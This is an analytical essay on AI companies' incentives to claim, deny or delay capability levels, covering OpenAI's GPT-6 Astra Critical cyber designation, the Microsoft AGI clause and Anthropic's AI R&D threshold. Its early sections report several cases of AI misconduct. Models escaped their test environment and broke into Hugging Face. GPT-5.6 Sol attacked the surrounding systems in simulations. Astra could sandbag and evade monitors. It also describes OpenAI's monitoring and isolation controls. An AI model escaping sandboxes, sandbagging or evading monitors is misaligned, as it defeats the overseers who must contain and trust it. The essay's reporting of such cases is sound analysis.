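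Whether these results settle the designation depends on which of its two routes to Critical OpenAI used. Its summary of Astra's abilities matches the route that requires success against "many" well-defended systems, but OpenAI described attacks on only a few, so it had to judge that Astra could do the same elsewhere. The other route, carrying out new kinds of attack when given a general goal, doesn't require many targets, but OpenAI didn't say separately whether Astra had met it. Caution makes sense here, since underestimating such a model could be much more harmful than guarding it too closely.

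#### What the designation delayed

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, only partly because of the threshold. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that models other than Astra had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons to slow down.

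After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It's hard to say how much of this would have happened without the threshold. Other measures are easier to attribute to it. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, whereas other powerful models had to be monitored only during certain kinds of training and testing.

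The monitoring system looks for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The five commercial levels don't commit the company to any similar expense.

OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, although its framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Continuing may have been consistent with that wording, because OpenAI had described its safeguards by the time it confirmed the designation. But in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the framework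 in mid-August. OpenAI was therefore still deciding the standard for Critical models while developing the first model that had to meet it.

#### What it restricted

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the designation. Most customers would get a version with limits on cybersecurity work. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. More defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

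In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, OpenAI added separate filters and monitoring. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The monitoring may also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

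The designation meant OpenAI also had to guard against unauthorised actions by Astra itself, because a model this good at hacking could do serious damage without a malicious user. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard security tasks in a simulation to see whether it would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

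But related properties can get worse even when a framework has a threshold for cyberattacks. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, and could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage that testers had requested. The framework has no level for how easy a model is to monitor, so it set no amount of decline that would have stopped the release.

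Brockman said at the launch that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but his remark didn't require a test, delay a training run or limit anyone's access. The Critical designation would have explained to a customer why Astra had refused to look for flaws in a company's network.

### Safeguards that don't wait for a level

OpenAI has since begun to tie more safeguards to stages in a model's development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

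OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out three stages, and a model has to pass a review before it moves from one to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company tests a model's alignment before staff can use it, then monitors it closely. When it releases a model to the public, it adds further protections against misuse and misbehaviour.

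This arrangement could catch a deceptive model that is below High for every tracked danger, because the alignment tests come before internal use whatever the model's level. It also fits the recent experience of OpenAI, which paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. As with the Hugging Face break-in, the pause followed a model's actions rather than its reaching a particular level.

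## When does a company gain by claiming a level?

Claiming a commercial level doesn't bring the duties that come with crossing a safety threshold, so the gains and losses depend on how investors, customers, recruits, business partners and governments respond. In a simple model, a company claims a level when

F + C + R > K + G + L

The left side adds up the expected gains in funding (F), customers (C) and recruits (R). The right side adds up the expected losses from contracts (K), government regulation (G) and lost credibility (L). Each expected gain or loss is its size multiplied by the chance that it happens.

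This model simplifies how companies behave, since executives disagree with one another and sometimes probably just say what they think. The model is still useful because it predicts which changes should make claims more common, and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft changed often enough to compare that prediction with what happened.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company is deciding whether to announce that its new model is an "innovator". The figures here are invented. If everyone believes the announcement, the company expects to gain $500 million: $300 million from better terms with investors, $150 million from new customers and $50 million from researchers who will accept lower pay to join. It expects new regulation to cost $60 million. It also has a contract worth $1 billion that ends once the company reaches this level. Its lawyers see a 20% chance that the announcement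 would count as reaching it, so the expected cost is $200 million. If outsiders show that the claim is false, the company will lose $800 million in business.

Suppose "innovator" means solving at least 90 of 100 published research problems. Anyone can rerun the test, and the company thinks its model has a 50% chance of falling short. The expected cost of lost credibility is 0.5 × $800 million = $400 million. This brings the total cost of claiming the level to $660 million, so the company doesn't claim it.

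If "innovator" means only "AI that can aid in invention", as in the short wording of OpenAI's level 4, a critic would struggle to prove that the model isn't one. The chance of embarrassment drops to 5% and the expected loss of credibility to $40 million. The total cost is now $300 million, so the company makes the announcement.

Vagueness also has a downside, because investors may ignore a term if they notice that it could mean almost anything. If that halves the expected gain from claiming a level, the company is better off not making the claim, unless the contract ends.

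| Situation (millions of dollars) | Gain | Contract | Regulation | Credibility | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise definition | 500 | 200 | 60 | 400 | −160 |
| Vague definition, fully believed | 500 | 200 | 60 | 40 | +200 |
| Vague definition, half the gain | 250 | 200 | 60 | 40 | −50 |
| Vague definition, half the gain, no contract | 250 | 0 | 60 | 40 | +150 |
| Precise definition, better model | 500 | 200 | 60 | 40 | +200 |

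In the last row, the company has improved its model until it has only a 5% chance of failing the 90-problem test, which has the same effect on the sum as making the definition vaguer. Someone who sees only the announcement can't tell whether the model improved, the definition loosened or a contract stopped mattering.

### What does a claim bring in?

Most of the evidence on gains concerns the promise of AGI. Fortune (2025) credits the idea with helping OpenAI raise billions of dollars. AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024) studies how generative AI companies planned to make money, and concludes that this requires studying how the concept of AGI had served them as a "lodestar".

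The promise also attracted staff. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), Altman recalled that OpenAI's early pitch to researchers was "just come build AGI". He said hardly anyone else dared to say this at the time, so the pitch put off 99% of people and left the original thinkers. OpenAI could often hire them for much less than its competitors paid.

A company might gain less by saying that AGI has arrived than by saying that it is coming. A researcher who wants to build AGI has less reason to join a company that claims to have built it already, and an investor might start asking for profits.

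There is less evidence about customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Brockman argued that buyers should care about the price of a completed task, and the company said Astra outperformed its predecessor on software engineering at roughly 57% lower cost per task, according to TechRepublic. A customer can compare that figure with its own bills, but it is less clear what the customer would do differently if it learned that the model was AGI.

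### Who would have gained from declaring AGI?

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is the best available test of the model because, for years, it tied money and legal rights to a single level.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Declaring AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights to later systems and left OpenAI free to keep them or sell them elsewhere. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was loose enough to make an early declaration hard to refute. Willison quotes the columnist Matt Levine, who in 2023 imagined OpenAI's board paying the investors their capped return, dismissing them and going back to benefiting humanity. But OpenAI had taken Microsoft's money because it needed a lot of capital for computing, and a partner who felt cheated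 might not supply more.

In December 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial definition of AGI the year before. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Declaring AGI would still have freed OpenAI and ended Microsoft's rights to later technology, but the condition was much harder to meet, and Microsoft's full return would have been in sight by then.

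This definition has little to do with what a system can do. A model that proved famous theorems but lost money wouldn't qualify, whereas an ordinary advertising product that could earn $10 billion a year for ten years might. It is more precise than the charter's definition, but the reported wording requires the ability to make the profits rather than the profits themselves, so the two companies could have argued for years over a forecast.

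By August 2025, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and was reportedly pushing to remove the clause. Fortune reported that Microsoft had considered walking away from the deal. The mere possibility of a declaration therefore seems to have given OpenAI bargaining power.

The companies announced new terms on 28 October 2025 in OpenAI's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. If the panel agreed, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would also end at AGI, as would the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to offer OpenAI's models to developers.

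Microsoft had much less to lose from a declaration of AGI than before, since it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI. It also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so for every dollar of income it lost when OpenAI stopped paying, its stake might have gained up to 27 cents in value. A smaller benefit was that a declaration would apparently have lifted the agreement's limit on the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology.

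The panel should have made a false declaration riskier for OpenAI, since a public rejection would have embarrassed the company. However, The Decoder reported that the companies hadn't named the panel's members, its criteria or even a definition of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no shared definition or timeline in a joint podcast. OpenAI also kept control of the timing, because the panel would start work only after OpenAI made a declaration.

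OpenAI's *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (27 February 2026) confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been achieved were unchanged, but did not give the definition. A verified declaration of AGI would still have benefited OpenAI and hurt Microsoft.

The statement came out on the day OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round, which may have added a different incentive. The Information had already reported that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment could depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or going public. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*.

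Filings later confirmed that either a public share offering or another milestone could force Amazon to pay, but the milestone's definition is redacted. Altman told CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that the milestone wasn't AGI. His remark doesn't quite settle the matter, because he ruled out deals that stop when AGI is reached, while the reported condition would have started a payment when OpenAI reached it.

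OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, published on 27 April 2026, extended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stayed the same, but the total was capped. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but immediately lost its exclusivity, and OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud company. Under these terms, neither company would gain or lose from a declaration that a level had been reached.

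| Terms | Effect of a declaration on OpenAI | Effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Free to keep or sell later technology | Loses rights to later technology |
| $100 billion definition, reported in 2024 | The same freedom, once its systems can produce the profits | The same loss, with its full return in sight |
| October 2025, if the panel agrees | Stops sharing revenue and can license more freely | Loses revenue, exclusivity and research rights, but keeps models and products to 2032 |
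| February 2026 | As in October 2025 | As in October 2025 |
| April 2026 | None in the published terms | None in the published terms |

On paper, the clause gave OpenAI a reason to claim AGI. From 2019 until April 2026, the company stood to gain from a successful declaration, and the April amendment removed that gain. The risk of a fight with its largest partner, the $100 billion condition or a possible rejection by the panel could have held OpenAI back. These obstacles all applied to a formal declaration, so an executive who speculated about AGI in an interview had much less to fear.

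### "Welcome to the AGI era"

At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September 2026, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He expected people to look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. According to The Next Web (2026), he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then added, "I think we're there." He closed the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era."

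In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler recounts an exchange reported by The New Stack. A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Brockman's statements would be hard to disprove because he described his own belief and guessed what future observers would conclude. A critic couldn't refute him by finding a task at which Astra failed. In the model's terms, he risked very little credibility and still produced a headline.

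The choice of definition also helped. The Next Web reports that OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, whereas its charter refers to economically valuable work. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which tests real-world work, bears on the charter's definition, but TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials didn't include it. The reason may be innocent, such as unfinished testing, but readers who wanted to compare Astra with the charter's definition didn't get the most relevant score.

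#### Altman's dismissal

Two days before the launch, Altman had been much less enthusiastic about the term, calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He said this in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, the first episode of a podcast by the journalist Alex Heath. Sources had announced the episode for 1 September.

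So within a single week, OpenAI's chief executive dismissed AGI as marketing and its president used the term at a product launch. This could be a strategy to get publicity while the chief executive appears restrained. It could also mean that they hadn't agreed on what to say, or that Brockman cares more about the idea. Someone can think a term is badly defined and still think a model deserves it, so their remarks contradict each other less than they seem to.

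#### How others responded

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, had a direct interest in the claim because Brockman had posted that its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, was now "saturated". The foundation thought Astra was meaningful progress towards generalisation but was "not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the test measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. He doubted that any single test could cover something called "general".

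Walsh also promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That promise is riskier now, because the later GPT-6.2 Astra rarely missed the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues published in November. Its remaining mistakes may be enough to prove Walsh right, but they would be little evidence of whether it can do most paid jobs.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objected to both of OpenAI's definitions. The charter's definition contains a value judgment, because what counts as economically valuable work depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. "Smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. She didn't believe Astra was AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. If she is right, critics can't establish that OpenAI is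 wrong either, which is why a company risks little by claiming a vague term.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia could profit from the excitement as both a supplier to OpenAI and a shareholder in it. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way. Nvidia was also contributing $30 billion to OpenAI's February funding round. Huang may well believe what he wrote, but his agreement adds little independent evidence.

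Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and joked that OpenAI had no reason not to use it. But he also gave a reason against using it, warning that grand announcements feed the public backlash against AI when people's daily lives don't change. The simple model has no separate term for this backlash, which could later lead to stricter regulation or make customers stop believing the company.

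### Did the end of the clause lead to the claim?

Tech Trenches, a commentary site, points out that Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days after the April amendment. The timing fits the incentive model, since talk of AGI could no longer start a dispute over Microsoft's payments. Brockman mentioned that the trigger was gone, but he was answering a question about a formal declaration.

But OpenAI's leaders had talked this way before. In early February 2026, while the clause was still in force, a Forbes profile quoted Altman as saying that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", as Techmeme's *A profile of Sam Altman* records. A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). Nadella told Forbes that he didn't think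 they were anywhere close to AGI, as *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress and OpenAI Microsoft Relationship* recounts.

Those reactions can support either side. Someone who thinks the contract mattered can point out that Altman retreated while the clause existed, and that Nadella, whose company would have lost revenue, denied that AGI was near. Someone who doubts it can reply that Altman made the remark anyway, that he may have retreated because it was an exaggeration, and that Nadella may have been giving his honest opinion. The later release of Astra showed that OpenAI's models still had a lot of room to improve in February.

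Altman's other statements don't follow the contract closely either. Later in February, he said that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July he used a stronger term, the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people. It also quotes an analyst, Brian Jackson, who disagreed because OpenAI's models weren't setting their own goals or sustaining themselves.

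| Date | Speaker | Statement | AGI clause in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Altman | AGI is "not a super useful term" | Yes |
| Early February 2026 | Altman | "We basically have built AGI", later softened | Yes |
| Late February 2026 | Altman | AGI feels "pretty close at this point" | Yes |
| July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | No |
| 1 September 2026 | Altman | AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term" | No |
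| 3 September 2026 | Brockman | "I think we're there" | No |

Altman used and dismissed such terms both while the clause was in force and after it ended. The apparent change in September was largely due to a different person speaking.

Brockman's remarks offer another explanation. Earlier in 2026, during the legal battle between Elon Musk and OpenAI, he said the company was 80% of the way to AGI. TechYes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026) reports him saying that its models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world". At Astra's launch, he stressed that the model could operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets and web pages, often at superhuman speed. If the missing 20% was a connection to the world, Astra supplied a good part of it. A percentage of the way to AGI has no defined unit, but he described the same gap on both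 occasions.

Astra was also much more capable by other measures, including the hacking tests that led to its Critical designation. An executive who believed in AGI as a goal would have had more reason to announce it in September than in April, regardless of the contract. The end of the clause probably explains why Brockman's claim was informal better than it explains why he made it in September. OpenAI no longer had anything to gain from a formal declaration under the published terms, and an informal claim could no longer alarm Microsoft.

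#### The share offering

At the same time, the prospect of selling shares to the public was becoming a second incentive. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed an S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before such a sale. Investors valued it at $852 billion at the time. According to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, OpenAI hadn't decided on the timing and warned that "it may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

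Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* connects the AGI talk to the share sale and to OpenAI's reported hope of a valuation above $1 trillion. On that view, OpenAI plays the term down when competitors are ahead and plays it up when it has something to sell. But Gizmodo's example of OpenAI playing it down is Altman calling AGI "not a super useful term", which the article dates to earlier in 2026. Altman said it in August 2025, when OpenAI had a new flagship model, GPT-5, to sell.

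Whatever the redacted milestone is, the filing also gave OpenAI another route to Amazon's $35 billion, one that doesn't require claiming AGI. Once OpenAI notifies Amazon of a confidential filing, Amazon has to buy its remaining shares within four weeks of the notice or five business days after the S-1 becomes public, whichever is later.

A higher share price is still a plausible motive, and it fits the model's prediction that companies make more claims when they have more to gain from investors. The only evidence that it influenced Brockman is that the filing came first. ‘We now have an AI research intern’ (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI still had no timeline for the offering in late September, when Altman told a developer conference that the company now had its AI research intern. A public S-1 would be a better place to look for the incentive's effect, because securities law makes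 a company answerable for what it tells investors there. OpenAI would risk much more by describing Astra as AGI in that document than it did by doing so at a press briefing.

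## When does a company gain by denying or delaying a level?

A company that declares its model has crossed a safety threshold has to pay for safeguards, answer harder questions and perhaps postpone a product. The simple incentive model leaves out these burdens. If the required security costs $30 million a month, a lab saves $90 million by taking three months longer to conclude that its model has crossed the threshold. This can happen without anyone lying, because staff who are unsure only have to ask for more tests.

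Safeguards can also take time. In its share sale prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new base model by more than a month to better protect its models from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors.

An ability that crosses a safety threshold can also be a selling point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI. By his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic said it planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion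 and $62.5 billion before costs.

Anthropic had a reason to tell investors that its Claude models were speeding up its research, but also to avoid concluding that the speed-up was large enough to cross its AI R&D threshold.

### A definition that kept changing

Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024 and has revised it at least four times.

| In force from | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
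| October 2024 | AI fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeds up "effective scaling" (gains from computing power and better algorithms combined) |
| March 2025 | The same two conditions, now as separate thresholds |
| February 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress is double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI |
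| July 2026 | As in April, but the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without much help from AI |

The April revision was partly a clarification. Readers had noticed that the February wording could mean either that AI progress had doubled or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant progress. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also began to count a doubling that the company might "observe or expect", so a forecast could be enough to cross the threshold.

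The July revision made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to 0.7 times its best past pace without AI tools, but runs at 1.5 times that pace with them. Progress is then 1.5 / 0.7 ≈ 2.1 times as fast as it would have been, which is enough under the April wording. But it is only 1.5 times the best past pace, which isn't enough under the July wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) measures that past pace over at least three generations of models. The July version also requires that continuing the trend "seems likely to" bring even greater acceleration, while the April version required only that it "could".

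Anthropic put this change into force on 8 July, a week before the assessment date for its next risk report. A company that wanted to avoid declaring a level might change the wording just before an assessment. But Anthropic recorded the change in its changelog and explained its reasons. The new wording probably didn't alter the verdict either, because Anthropic judged in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research.

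### The February report

Before these revisions, Anthropic was already struggling to rule out the lower threshold, which concerns entry-level researchers. On 10 February 2026 it determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross that threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgment had become more subjective than it would like.

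If Opus 4.6 had crossed the entry-level threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. It is hard to argue that the company was simply avoiding the work, since it did something similar without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, though, its rewritten policy no longer included that threshold, so Anthropic never had to decide whether its next model crossed it.

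Anthropic released the rewritten policy with its first Risk Report, in which it argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument and did not think the report adequately supported it.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed, and METR's own research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

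METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating a whole field since its release. A low rating can be right even when a company defends it badly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, so an outsider with only the public report would have had trouble telling whether the rating was right. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version after the review.

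### Eight times as much code

Anthropic was meanwhile publishing much more impressive productivity figures. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated the effect on research as a whole. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, but every economic model he tried showed research more than doubling in speed, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

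Under a textbook formula, if coding accounts for a share *a* of what produces research and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8ᵃ. Output doubles if that share is one third and reaches 2.8 times its original level if it is one half.

Doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report producing eight times as much code while progressing less than twice as fast, and customers are more likely to remember the code figure.

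Staff surveys are open to the same problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic what survey question had produced the published 4x figure and how long people had spent answering it. The post argued that if Anthropic didn't think the survey meant much, it should say so or leave such surveys out of future system cards. A vague productivity figure can help sell a product without committing the company to a view on whether it has crossed the threshold.

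### The August report and METR's reply

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One reason was that Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning models now scored too close to the top for the results to show how much they had improved. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was also writing a "large majority" of the code for Anthropic's products and internal systems.

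Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that AI hadn't caused the faster progress of 2025, but believed that its models had become a key factor in keeping up the pace.

Anthropic's policy didn't require a review of this report, because the company hadn't concluded that any model was past the threshold. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for a review but hadn't. Anthropic still gave METR the private version and a large amount of other internal data.

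METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration. It calculated from figures in the private version that the factor was 1.97. The public report's "less than a factor of 2" is accurate, but someone who read only that version could just as easily have imagined 1.3. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold hadn't been crossed by July.

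### How much faster was Anthropic moving?

METR published a broader investigation on the same day. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it accepts free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

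The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the central result, that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

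When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Perhaps the tests had understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was, or perhaps other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

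METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so messier research might not have sped up as much.

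#### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought METR's estimates met both conditions in Anthropic's policy. As she reads it, progress has to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and the increase has to be plausibly due to AI. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the redacted material.

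The policy also compares progress with what Anthropic would expect today without much help from AI, and that comparison can give a different answer. Take the central estimate of 1.9 and suppose that AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would have run at

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

times the old pace. Anthropic would then be moving 1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI, well short of double. At the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives 2.8 / 1.36 ≈ 2.1, which is just enough. This is only one way to interpret METR's 80%, but it shows how two people could accept all of METR's figures and disagree about the threshold.

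Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research could help a less careful company do the same. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead or avoid criticism would also raise it. METR at least kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

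### Three drafts and a system card

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the weeks around METR's publication.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold but has designated no current model as exceeding it |
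| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

In the last of these documents, Anthropic said it had based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed the line about not having designated any current model.

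The system card and the second amendment can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other, because the card assesses one model and the amendment concerns the company's pace of progress. Suppose Anthropic's progress up to Mythos 5.2 had been 1.8 times the old rate, and it expected 2.3 times the old rate over the next year. It could then conclude that the company had met the threshold but Mythos 5.2 hadn't, because its policy counts an expected doubling.

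A customer or safety researcher who read only the card would have thought Anthropic was still below the threshold. An investor who read only the amendment would have known that the company had met it, but not that Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who didn't read share-sale documents could easily have missed the news.

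A company has good reason to base its decision on forecasts. Test results come months after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for the trend to show in those results will always declare the level too late. But forecasts are hard to check. METR's list of things it couldn't discuss included forecasts for future models, and the amendment didn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

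It is also uncertain what the declaration requires, and Anthropic said in the amendment that it was still "evaluating the implications". Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold. If only future models are past it, Anthropic could argue that a report on its current models doesn't trigger the rule. It may never use that argument, because its plan for this threshold includes outside review of its Risk Reports and METR had already reviewed part of the August report.

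### What US securities law asks of a company

Investors can sue over the prospectus, unlike a system card. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can claim damages if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it omitted a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

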